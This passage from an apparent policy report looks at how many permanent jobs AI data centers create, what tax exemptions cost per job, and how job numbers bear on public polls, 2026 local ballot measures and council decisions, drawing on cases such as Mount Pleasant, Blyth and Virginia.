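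The state lost less than the headlines suggested, because Foxconn had to deliver jobs and investment to receive most of the incentives. But state and local governments had spent roughly $400 million by 2020, mostly on land, roads and utilities for a factory that Foxconn never built at the planned size.

Microsoft then took over part of the site. It announced a $1 billion data center on 315 acres in 2023 and raised the investment to $3.3 billion in 2024, according to Insight on Business' *Microsoft’s Mount Pleasant data center fully operational*. Job forecasts also rose.

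| Date | Permanent jobs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | Forecast for the first phase |
| 2023 | 460 | Forecast for the whole site in 2034 |
| 2025 | About 500 | Forecast for the first data center by the end of 2026 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | Forecast for the completed phase of development |
| June 2026 | Nearly 550 | People working full time at the first data center |
| June 2026 | 800 | Forecast once the second data center is running |

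The 2023 forecasts come from a village planning document in BizTimes' *Microsoft’s Mount Pleasant data center expected to create 200 jobs*. The 2025 forecasts come from a Microsoft (2025) fact sheet and include contractors as well as employees. The headcount of nearly 550 is from Microsoft (2026), and Wisconsin Public Radio reported the forecast of 800.

Microsoft's site is one of the few AI data centers with a published headcount after opening. It has 550 workers, and Microsoft passed its target of 500 six months early. The site cost $3.3 billion, or about $6 million per permanent job, which is less than half the figure for any data center in the earlier table of announcements. The first data center covers about 1.2 million square feet, or one worker per 2,200 square feet. That is more than twice the density of Virginia's data centers and almost exactly what Oracle expects in Shackelford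 County, which makes Oracle's forecast more believable. However, some of the 550 may be installing equipment and could leave once the servers are in place.

The second data center appears to create fewer jobs for the money. It would cost $4 billion (Allwork.Space, 2025) and add about 250 jobs, or one per $16 million. The village has approved up to 15 more data centers, and Casey (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* that planners had backed a revised design with fewer buildings but over 5.8 million square feet. Microsoft would probably need most of that space to reach 2,000 jobs.

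Construction employed many more people. Nearly 10,000 worked on the first data center over two years. For its new data centers in the area, Microsoft forecast in a 2025 fact sheet a peak of just over 2,960 construction workers and 12.1 million hours of work, or about 5,800 job-years. The 550 permanent workers would need more than ten years to work as many hours.

Microsoft's first data center employs about 4% as many people as Foxconn promised to, but around half as many as Foxconn actually does, on land that would otherwise probably have no jobs. The data center also uses some of the roads and utilities that taxpayers bought for Foxconn. Mount Pleasant had agreed to pay Microsoft up to $5 million a year in incentives. According to the village's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, the company decided in September 2026 to redirect that money, which will let the village lower property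 taxes.

### Blyth, England

Blyth is a port in Northumberland, in northeast England, where coal mining and a power station once provided many of the jobs. The start-up Britishvolt planned a £3.8 billion battery factory nearby, with 3,000 jobs on site and another 5,000 at suppliers. The company ran out of money and collapsed in January 2023 without opening the factory. It had fewer than 300 employees, most of whom lost their jobs immediately.

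The British government had offered about £100 million but made the money conditional on construction progress, so it paid nothing. Taxpayers did much better in Blyth than in Mount Pleasant, although the Blyth factory failed more completely. A government can limit its losses on a risky factory by paying only for finished work.

In 2024 the investment firm Blackstone announced a data center campus worth up to £10 billion on the site. Northumberland County Council gave up its right to buy back the land in return for £110 million from Blackstone for a local investment fund. The British government has forecast that the campus will create 4,000 jobs, including 1,200 in construction. The other 2,800 almost certainly include jobs at suppliers and local businesses, because 2,800 workers on site would be five times as many as at Microsoft's first data center in Mount Pleasant.

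| | Mount Pleasant | Blyth |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs promised | 13,000 | 3,000 on site, 5,000 at suppliers |
| Factory jobs delivered | Roughly 1,000 | None at the factory |
| Public money spent on the factory | Roughly $400 million by 2020 | None of the £100 million offered |
| Data center jobs | Nearly 550 on site | 4,000 forecast, including construction and probably suppliers |

### What would the site get otherwise?

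A planned factory may never open, so a county should compare a data center with the likely alternatives for the site. These could be a factory, a warehouse, a smaller data center or vacant land.

Suppose a county has an offer from a data center with 100 permanent jobs and hopes to attract a factory with 1,000. If timing didn't matter, waiting would bring more jobs on average whenever the chance of getting the factory was above 10%. But the data center could open in two years, while the county might need eight years to find a manufacturer and get the factory built. Over the next 20 years, the data center would provide 1,800 job-years and the factory 12,000, so the chance of getting the factory would need to be at least 15% for waiting to match the data center. A county that badly needs jobs now might want better odds.

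A large, flat site near a highway, a railroad and other car plants has a high chance of attracting a manufacturer, especially if one has already visited. A closed mill in a small town, such as the one in Jay, Maine, probably has a low chance. Officials tend to hear about the odds from people who want to sell them something, so a good test is how many manufacturers have made a written offer for the site in the past five years.

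Mount Pleasant and Blyth are weak evidence that data centers push out factories, because both factories had already failed or shrunk when the data center companies arrived. Mount Pleasant also had room for both a factory and a data center. A county loses a factory to a data center only if a manufacturer wants the site or its electricity and can't find a good substitute nearby. Clear cases are hard to find, partly because a manufacturer that learns no power is available may look elsewhere without telling anyone.

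Data centers and factories are more likely to compete for electricity than for land, because a large grid connection is harder to find than a site. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some new housing developments in west London might have to wait until 2035 for power, partly because data centers had taken the spare capacity. A factory that needed a similar connection would have joined the same queue.

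Where the grid is full, even a small chance of attracting a factory can make it worth holding power for one. With 100 MW, a data center would employ about 160 people at Virginia's average rate, and a car plant with Hyundai's current workforce would employ about 2,100. Holding the power for the car plant would bring more jobs on average if the chance of getting the plant were above 8%. The threshold would be under 2% if the alternative were a data center with as few workers per megawatt as Meta's El Paso campus.

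A county or utility can support both a data center and factories, because most factories need much less power than a big AI campus. If El Paso's utility reserved 100 of the campus's 1,000 MW for manufacturers, the data center would lose about 30 permanent jobs at its planned staffing rate. The utility could release that power to the data center if no manufacturer signed up by a set deadline.

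## Subsidies per job and tax revenue

A county that gives up a large site and much of its spare electricity for 100 permanent jobs could still benefit overall if the data center pays enough tax. But states and counties often agree not to collect much of that tax.

### How the subsidies work

The largest subsidy is usually an exemption from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, a data center company would normally pay $60 in tax on every $1,000 it spends on servers. Thirty-eight states have some form of sales tax break for data centers, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026). The exemptions typically cover servers, racks, cables, generators and cooling equipment, and in some states building materials too.

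An exemption from a 6% sales tax on $5 billion of servers is worth $300 million. If the data center employs 200 people, that is $1.5 million per permanent job. When the company replaces the servers five years later at the same price, it saves another $300 million, probably without hiring anyone. After a second replacement, the total is $900 million, or $4.5 million per job.

The subsidy from a sales tax exemption grows with the number of servers a data center buys, not the number of people it hires. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data center companies' exempt purchases in Virginia rose by 53%, to $33.2 billion, between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Their tax savings rose by 50%, to $1.94 billion, while the number of jobs they reported rose by only 18%, to 9,395.

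Many local governments also offer property tax abatements, in which they don't collect part of the tax on a building and sometimes on its equipment. Signal Ohio reported that local governments in Ohio usually waive 75% for 15 to 30 years. If the tax on a $1 billion building were normally 2% a year, or $20 million, its owner would pay $5 million a year under such a deal. Over 15 years, the abatement would cost local governments $225 million.

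States have been bad at predicting what their tax exemptions will cost. Ohio expected to lose $136 million in fiscal 2025 but reported a loss of nearly $1.6 billion for 2025. Texas raised its estimate for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report from the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First. The report found that at least 10 states were losing more than $100 million a year, and that 12 of the 32 states with exemptions didn't publish the cost. No state capped a company's savings or the program's total cost.

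Bloomberg Government and other news outlets report Virginia's cost for fiscal 2025 as $1.6 billion. That seems to be the loss to the state alone, while the $1.94 billion includes regional and local sales taxes. When Virginia approved the exemption in 2010, it expected to lose about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute.

### Subsidy per job

Critics often say that a data center job costs taxpayers $1.95 million. The figure comes from Kasia Tarczynska's *Money Lost to the Cloud*, published by Good Jobs First in October 2016. Tarczynska wrote in Common Dreams (2016) that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Facebook had received more than $2 billion in subsidies for 11 data centers with 1,174 long-term jobs. According to Owens, the most expensive deal was for Apple's data center in Maiden, North Carolina, at $6.4 million per promised job.

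The figure is ten years old and covers only very large deals, so it doesn't represent the average data center, even from that time. Ohio recently gave Ark Data Centers an exemption worth $4.5 million for 10 jobs, or $450,000 per job. But some newer deals cost much more. Sherwood News estimates that Meta will get $3.3 billion in tax breaks for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, based on the project's original size of $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). With the 500 jobs Meta first promised, that is $6.6 million per job.

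Statewide exemptions also cost a lot per job. Illinois's exemption cost $371 million in 2023, and its data centers had created 534 permanent jobs by the end of 2024, so one year's exemption came to about $700,000 per job. Virginia's came to $207,000 per job in fiscal 2025, about twice the average pay in the state's data centers, which JLARC puts at about $100,000. In total, the exemption cost Virginia's state and local governments about $1 billion more than all the state's data center workers were paid.

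Factories usually get much smaller subsidies per job than data centers do. In Slattery and Zidar's sample of large subsidy deals, which includes offices as well as factories, the average deal was worth $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs. Chip plants are among the most expensive factories to subsidize. New York offered Micron up to $5.5 billion in state tax credits for a site with 9,000 planned jobs.

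| Deal | Subsidy | Permanent jobs promised | Subsidy per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish, original plan | $3.3 billion | 500 | $6.6 million |
| Good Jobs First's 11 data centers | Over $2 billion | 1,174 | $1.95 million |
| Micron, New York, state credits only | $5.5 billion | 9,000 | $611,000 |
| Ark, Ohio | $4.5 million | 10 | $450,000 |
| Foxconn, Wisconsin, original plan | $3 billion | 13,000 | $231,000 |
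| Slattery and Zidar's average large deal | $178 million | 1,500 | $119,000 |

Ark's data center, with 10 jobs, cost less in subsidies per job than Micron's factory, even excluding Micron's federal money. Factories are therefore not always cheaper per job, but the biggest data centers cost several times as much per job as even an expensive factory.

*Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (National Taxpayers Union, 2026) defends equipment exemptions as good tax policy rather than subsidies. The usual argument is that sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and that taxing a company's machines as well as its products taxes the same value twice. Many states exempt factory machinery for this reason. Lists of factory subsidies often leave that exemption out, so the factory figures in the table may be too low. Even if the exemption is not a subsidy, a state that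 gives up $1.6 billion a year has to find that money elsewhere.

JLARC's 2024 audit found that each $1 million of Virginia's exemption adds 84 jobs, or about $12,000 per job, which is more favorable than any of these figures. The state's average incentive adds 58 jobs per $1 million. The 84 jobs include construction workers and people at suppliers and local shops. At that rate, the state's $683 million share of the exemption in fiscal 2023 would account for about 57,000 of the 74,000 jobs that JLARC links to data centers, so the result is believable only if most of Virginia's data centers wouldn't be there without the exemption. JLARC also found that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up, slightly better than the average of 41 cents.

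### Would the data centers have come anyway?

A tax exemption costs the state nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the state would never have collected the tax. If the company would have come anyway, the state loses the full amount and gains no additional jobs.

Suppose a state gives the $300 million exemption to each of ten data centers with 200 jobs apiece. If nine came because of the exemption, the state gained 1,800 jobs and lost $300 million in tax from the one that would have come anyway, or about $167,000 per added job. If only three came because of it, the state gained 600 jobs and lost $2.1 billion from the other seven, or $3.5 million per added job.

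Estimates of the share of data center investment that is due to state tax exemptions vary widely. In 2019, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption wouldn't have happened there without it, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation. JLARC has since used a figure as high as 100%. Georgia's evaluators used the 90% figure in a 2022 study, when they had little data of their own. By 2025 they had tax records from 34 Georgia data centers and a database covering all 50 states. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, then estimated that only 30% of data center construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

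The lower figure is more convincing because it is based on much better data and accounts for competition from neighboring states that have their own exemptions. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which supports the exemption, similarly predicted that data center investment would fall by 35% without it, according to WYSU's *Study* (2025). If a business group expects about two-thirds of the investment to come anyway, a state should hesitate to assume that only 10% would.

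Brookings also suggests that tax breaks have little effect on where the largest data centers are built. Bahar and Wright estimate that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, and conclude that the location of those data centers depends on power, land and fiber. Their estimate is 62% in counties with colocation data centers, so subsidies may matter more there.

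How investment was measured probably explains part of the gap between 2% and 62%. With a 6% sales tax, a company would have to buy exempt equipment worth ten times its construction costs to save 62% of those costs. The 62% may be so high because colocation tenants buy their own servers, which are exempt but don't count as construction spending. The 2% also looks low, since JLARC estimates that a typical new data center costing $250 million to $325 million saves about $9 million to $15.5 million at the start, or roughly 4% to 5%, and more whenever it replaces equipment.

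A saving of 4%, or $400 million on a $10 billion project, can still decide between two otherwise equally good sites. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, though they have an obvious reason to say so. JLARC also points out that California and northern New Jersey, which have no exemption, have fairly small data center markets for their location, but California's high electricity prices would put off many data centers anyway. Still, a state that dropped its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs would probably lose some projects, though states would lose far fewer if they all dropped theirs together.

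Virginia's Department of Taxation estimates that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring state and local governments $5.3 billion in tax over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in sales tax lost to the exemption. The department assumes that 90% of the investment depends on the exemption, and calculates that the exemption leaves governments $1.3 billion better off. With Georgia's figure of 30%, the same method reverses that conclusion and puts them $3.9 billion worse off. The exemption pays for itself only if at least 75% of the investment depends on it.

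In Georgia's own evaluation, Justice and Shepherd put the state's net loss from the exemption at $433 million in 2025, rising to $780 million in 2030. These figures are too high because they count all the exempted tax as lost, including tax from data centers that wouldn't have come without it. Leaving out the tax from those data centers reduces the 2025 loss to about $290 million. Justice and Shepherd also estimate that the exemption adds $2.86 to the state's economy for each dollar of revenue lost, compared with $1.32 if the state had spent the dollar on public services. So the exemption could hurt the state's budget and still help its economy, although much of that gain comes from construction.

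### A large tax base with few people

The best argument for hosting a data center is its effect on the county's budget rather than the jobs it creates. It can pay a lot of property tax while adding very few children to the schools and cars to the roads. Suppose a factory hires 1,000 people, and half of them move to the county with one child each. At $15,000 a year per child, the schools need another $7.5 million a year. On the same assumptions, a data center with 100 workers costs the schools $750,000 a year.

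Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburban county of about 440,000 people near Washington, D.C., is the standard example of local tax revenue from data centers. It has roughly half of the state's data centers. JLARC found that they provided 31% of the county's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023. They paid $733 million in property taxes in 2024, a third of the county's total, according to *How do data centers benefit the state's economy*, a pro-industry handout on the Minnesota legislature's website.

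That is about $1,700 per resident. If Loudoun also has half of Virginia's data center workers, or about 4,000 people, the county collects about $180,000 a year in local tax for each permanent job. It has used the money to lower its real estate tax rate and build up reserves. For a household there, the tax cut is probably worth more than the small chance that one of its members gets a data center job.

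A rural county can benefit too. Mecklenburg County, on Virginia's border with North Carolina, attracted Microsoft mainly because it had a suitable site ready when the company was looking. County staff told JLARC that data center revenue had helped build new schools. JLARC doesn't publish the county's exact revenue because doing so could reveal an individual company's taxes.

Other counties can't count on Loudoun's results, however. Much of the revenue in Virginia comes from a local tax on business equipment, which some states don't have. Revenue also varies within Virginia because some counties have cut their rates to attract data centers. JLARC calculated that, over five years, the county with the highest revenue would collect $10.8 million from a data center with $150 million of computers, while the lowest would collect $0.4 million, or about $80,000 a year.

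Depreciation also reduces the revenue, because counties tax computers on their current value, which falls quickly. For example, a county might charge 4% and value the $150 million of equipment at 50% of its price in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth.

| Year | Taxable value | Tax at 4% | Tax after a 75% abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 million | $3.0 million | $0.75 million |
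| 2 | $60 million | $2.4 million | $0.60 million |
| 3 | $45 million | $1.8 million | $0.45 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $1.2 million | $0.30 million |
| 5 | $15 million | $0.6 million | $0.15 million |
| Total | | $9.0 million | $2.25 million |

Revenue goes back up when the company buys new servers. The Virginia Department of Taxation assumes that this happens every five years but notes that more companies are waiting longer. Loudoun has so many data centers of different ages that the ups and downs partly cancel out. In a rural county with a single campus, revenue could fall by 80% in four years, so it would be unwise to hire permanent teachers based on the first year's payment.

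A tax abatement can leave a community with even less. Tarczynska warned in 2016 that a stronger tax base was the best a community could hope for, and that it "evaporates" when governments waive the taxes, according to Good Jobs First. That slightly overstates the effect of a partial abatement, because $5 million a year from the $1 billion building would still be a lot of money for a small county. But a county that waives most of the tax to get 100 jobs is giving up revenue worth more than the jobs.

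A data center can bring a county substantial tax revenue while losing money for the state. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that localities get 68% of the tax revenue from data centers, while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption. In Georgia, local governments also bear much of the cost. They expect to lose $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026 through exemptions that the state awarded, according to AutoInformed's account of a later Good Jobs First report.

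### The Ohio cost-benefit study

Scioto Analysis, a policy consulting firm in Columbus, published *Data Center Policy in Ohio* in October 2026. In it, the firm tries to add up all the effects of data centers, including jobs, pollution, electricity prices and lost tax revenue.

| | 2013 to 2026 | 2027 to 2034, current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $77 billion | About $64 billion |
| Costs | $15 billion | $62 billion |
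| Net benefit | $62 billion | $2.4 billion |

Scioto expects future data centers to do much less good than past ones because it assumes that a county gets most of its new jobs from its first few data centers. Later ones still add pollution and raise electricity prices. Air pollution accounts for $41 billion of the future costs, and higher electricity bills for $16 billion. Across 10,000 combinations of Scioto's main assumptions, the median result under current policy was a net loss of $6.7 billion.

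Scioto's estimate of past benefits is almost certainly too high. It includes $75 billion in wages from about 96,000 new jobs. Even the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation credits data centers with supporting only 69,500 jobs in 2025, according to The Times Leader's *New data center report draws questions of accuracy, independence* (2026). Virginia has far more data center capacity than Ohio, but its operators reported fewer than 10,000 permanent jobs. If the true wage gain were a sixth of Scioto's estimate, the past benefits would roughly equal the costs.

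Scioto found that banning new data centers would be better for Ohio than current policy, because the state would keep most of the existing jobs and avoid the extra electricity costs. Requiring new data centers to build their own power plants, with 90% of the power from renewable sources, did best. Scioto acknowledges that its results depend heavily on its employment assumptions. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because lower job estimates would strengthen the case for a ban over current policy. New data centers would then bring even less in return for the same pollution.

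Scioto also surveyed 14 Ohio economists in May 2026. Ten agreed that tax incentives for data centers aren't an efficient way to create jobs, as The Times Leader's *Ohio economists believe taxpayer-subsidized data centers a bad idea* (2026) reported.

### Job requirements and recent changes

Most exemptions require the company to create jobs, but usually very few. In Virginia, a company must invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least 150% of the local average wage. In economically distressed areas, the minimum is $75 million and 10 jobs. A company can count all its data centers in a county together, so a company with five buildings there still needs only 50 jobs in total.

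Virginia requires fewer jobs per dollar from the largest projects. Its standard rule is one job for every $3 million invested. In 2023 the state offered to extend the exemption to 2040 for companies that invest $35 billion and create 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for those that invest $100 billion and create 2,500. Those terms amount to one job for every $35 million to $40 million, and only 100 of the jobs have to pay above-average wages.

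Georgia's job minimum used to be 20 in every county. Since 2022 it has been 5 in counties with fewer than 30,000 people, 10 in slightly larger ones and 25 in the rest. A lower minimum makes much more sense as a way to bring tax revenue to rural areas than as a way to create jobs.

Good Jobs First proposed a stricter rule in 2016 that would limit total subsidies to $50,000 per permanent job. A data center with 200 workers could then get at most $10 million, instead of $300 million for its first set of servers alone. Few hyperscale companies would change their plans for $10 million, so the limit would have nearly the same effect as repealing the subsidies.

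In 2026, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, but only eight states passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

| State | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed all its data center tax breaks |
| Arizona | Stopped granting new exemptions for three years |
| Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio | Governors paused their programs |
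| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers but kept it for new data centers |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption but added a tax on data centers' electricity use |
| Georgia | Kept the exemption after a repeal bill failed |

Tech Newsday's *Arizona freezes new data center tax breaks for three years* (2026) reports the Arizona change, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* reports the Georgia vote.

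*Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026) describes a change that will tax replacement equipment but still exempt new data centers. The change makes sense because most of the work comes during construction, and Washington can still compete for construction projects. JLARC had pointed out that companies in Virginia keep saving tax for years after most of the economic benefit has passed. The main risk is that a company will consider the future tax on replacements when it chooses a site, and go to a state that doesn't charge it.

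Virginia's state senators wanted to end the exemption, but the legislature settled on an energy tax that will raise up to $600 million a year, according to News From The States. That is less than a third of what the exemption cost state and local governments in fiscal 2025. The tax rises with a data center's electricity use and does not depend on how many people it employs.

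## How jobs affect local support: polls, votes and council decisions

Most Americans now oppose having a data center built near them, but few opponents cite the small number of permanent jobs as a reason. They usually cite water, electricity and pollution. Supporters mention jobs more than anything else. Low job numbers therefore probably don't create much opposition by themselves, but they leave supporters with little to set against opponents' complaints.

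### How many people want one nearby?

Polls differ widely on the size of the opposition. A Harvard and MIT survey from November 2025, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), found the least. About 40% of respondents supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A month later, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found more than 60% opposed. The table adds three later polls: Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank.

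| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salata Institute | November 2025 | 1,000 Americans | A data center in your area | 40% | 32% |
| Clark and Halsey | December 2025 | 2,247 registered voters | A hyperscale data center in your local area | Not given | Over 60% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | US adults | AI data centers in your area | About 25% | 71% |
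| National Security Institute | June 2026 | Over 3,200 adults | A new data center in your local area to support AI | Under 20% | 65% |
| ITIF | August 2026 | 2,007 adults | A new data center in your community | 26% | 46% |

One month's change in opinion can't explain the whole difference between the first two rows. YouGov ran both polls, but Clark and Halsey's respondents had just read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. The Harvard and MIT respondents rated a data center alongside a car factory, a warehouse and a petrochemical plant. Mentioning AI may matter too. ITIF found that 42% of Americans support building more data centers for online banking and video, while 31% support building more to train AI models.

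The National Security Institute says that support fell from nearly half to about 20% in six months. Some of that fall probably comes from comparing polls with different questions. But opposition has clearly grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which tracks the subject, found it 12 points higher than in March 2026.

### Who mentions jobs?

In April 2026 Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Among those in favor, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, about a fifth mentioned costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. A shortage of jobs wasn't among opponents' main reasons. Only about a quarter of Americans favor a local data center, so roughly one adult in seven both favors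 one and gives jobs as a reason.

The National Security Institute got similar answers two months later. Supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future", while opponents most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if a company proposed a data center nearby, and 59% chose higher energy or water prices, while 27% chose more jobs.

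Opponents' arguments online are much the same. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then grouped the opponents' arguments by topic. Resource use made up 43% of the arguments, and secretive or disputed siting 34%. The rest were mostly about politics and accountability, with no separate group for jobs. Reddit users aren't typical Americans, but their priorities on this issue seem to be the same.

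These answers can't show that jobs are irrelevant to opponents. People usually explain their opposition by naming a harm, so someone who would have accepted the noise in return for 1,000 jobs would probably still answer "noise".

"Jobs" was among the more common words opponents used in the National Security Institute's survey, though well behind "water" and "power". Some may have meant that data centers bring too few jobs, and others that AI will take jobs away. Annenberg found that Americans who expect AI to harm employment outnumber those who expect it to help by 46 percentage points. A company that advertises 100 jobs at an AI data center may remind people of that fear.

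### Do people expect jobs, and would they prefer a factory?

Nearly two-thirds of the Harvard and MIT respondents expected a data center to create long-term jobs, and fewer than 10% expected it to reduce them. But Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, a survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026, found that only 25% thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15% thought they were mostly bad. The rest saw no effect, weren't sure or had never heard of data centers.

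The two results are compatible, because someone can know that a data center with 50 workers creates long-term jobs without thinking that 50 jobs are much of a benefit. People who had heard a lot about data centers were more likely to call them bad for local jobs than people who had heard a little (26% versus 16%). They may have learned how few people data centers employ, or opponents may follow the news more closely.

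The Harvard and MIT survey also covered car factories. It scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, car factories 0.57 and online-shopping warehouses 0.61. Car factories were only slightly more popular than data centers, even though a car plant can employ many times as many people. Warehouses scored highest, although their jobs tend to pay less than jobs in a car plant. This ranking suggests that people did not judge projects mainly by the number of good jobs.

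Respondents' views on quality of life predicted their support nearly three times as well as any other factor in the survey. Jobs, electricity prices, pollution and growth had about equal weight. Jobs probably matter more than these results suggest, because a respondent who thinks a project will improve life in the community may be thinking partly of the work it brings.

Data centers came last among the ten kinds of development listed in ITIF's poll, behind warehouses, offices and power plants. The poll didn't include factories. When asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. Many of those who preferred empty land apparently don't think a modest number of jobs is worth having a data center nearby.

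### What survey experiments can show

A good way to test how much the number of jobs affects support is to tell some people that a proposed data center will employ 50 people and others that it will employ 500, keep everything else the same, and compare their support. Researchers have run several experiments on data centers, but apparently none in the United States that varies the number of jobs.

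Clark and Halsey varied how they described resource use. Some respondents learned that the Iowa site's monthly water use would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, and others that its electricity could supply 100,000 homes. The comparisons made little difference to their support. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and concludes that people judge the other three on their merits but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. If that is right, a company can't win over many opponents by adding 100 jobs.

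*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes an experiment in Germany in which respondents judged data centers with different characteristics. They strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the operator's nationality mattered a lot even compared with large increases in electricity prices. Support could therefore depend on who the employer is as well as how many people it employs.

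The most encouraging evidence for companies comes from the Rainey Center, a policy group that blames much of the opposition on misinformation. It reports that voters shifted a net 35 points toward support after hearing about blue-collar jobs, almost the same as after messages about taxes or about water and power. In the center's *Jobs Wins the Argument*, people chose between pairs of arguments for data centers. They picked the jobs argument in 65% of the pairs that included it, the highest rate of any argument.

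Jobs were the best of the nine arguments tested, but that doesn't show that they outweigh people's objections. The message described "blue-collar work that can't be outsourced" without giving a number of jobs, and it might do much worse if voters learned that the number was 50. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a report from a Caltech policy center, cites research in which news of lower property taxes barely raised support until people also heard that electricity rates hadn't gone up. People may likewise consider jobs only once they stop worrying about their bills.

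The National Security Institute also asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A data center with 100 workers earning $80,000 each would take 30 years to pay that much in wages, and most residents would receive none of it. People might accept less in a real negotiation than they said in the survey. But 22% wanted more than $1 million or refused at any price, and no realistic number of jobs would satisfy them.

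### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters could act on these opinions in the November 2026 midterms, when 41 local measures in 10 states sought to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

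*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), a University of Oslo study, counted 42 questions put to voters in eight states, 32 of them binding. The industry won none of them, so the list presumably leaves out Harwood. The share of voters against data centers ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%. Party made little difference. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, 80% voted against data centers, compared with 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

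These towns aren't representative of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organized. That may be why the margins were even larger than in most national polls. Still, voters rejected all seven of the measures that endorsed development.

The ballots didn't record voters' reasons, so the best evidence on motives comes from campaigns and reporting. Mahoney describes anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control, land use and the economic impact of AI. Only the last is likely to involve jobs. Earlier in the year, Fortune reported on a database of more than 1,200 local actions over data centers since early 2024, in which the most frequent concerns were grid capacity, water and transparency.

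Subsidies also drew complaints. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, where Meta is building its campus, said the people "closing our schools" were also "giving billions to data centers" (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Job numbers matter indirectly here, because a tax break is harder to defend when it brings few jobs. In a July 2026 poll of 2,202 registered voters, 77% were concerned about subsidies of unknown cost, the same share as for higher electricity bills and for deals made without public input (ARI, *Data Center National Polling*, 2026).

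### Why councils say no

According to Miklian, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centers by October 2026, 534 of them that year. Miklian found no record of any data center project in 256 of those counties, so officials there had no public offer of jobs to weigh.

The number of jobs matters more when a company has a specific proposal. In Birmingham, Alabama, residents and environmental advocates argued that data centers offered little in return for their noise and heavy use of utilities. In March 2026, the city council voted unanimously to pause new applications for large data centers for 180 days. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. People in both places weighed what the community would gain against what it would give up, and a bigger payroll might have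 helped the developer.

A company that offers few jobs also has less bargaining power. A manufacturer can threaten to take 2,000 jobs to the next county, and officials will worry about losing them. Miklian argues that the same threat is weaker from a data center company because residents don't expect many jobs anyway. Opponents of a data center would be glad to see it built elsewhere.

A council vote doesn't always stop a project, though. Birmingham's pause exempted two projects that were already applying for permits. Miklian found that companies had started building 16% of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026, so companies had little time to start building them. After adjusting for announcement date and size, the gap was about 8 percentage points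 and could be due to chance.

### Jay, Maine

Jay, a town in western Maine with fewer than 5,000 residents, offers the strongest case for a small number of jobs. An explosion damaged its paper mill in 2020, and the mill closed in 2023. The closure eliminated hundreds of well-paid jobs, and the mill had made up about 22% of the town's tax base, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* from the Maine Governor's Office.

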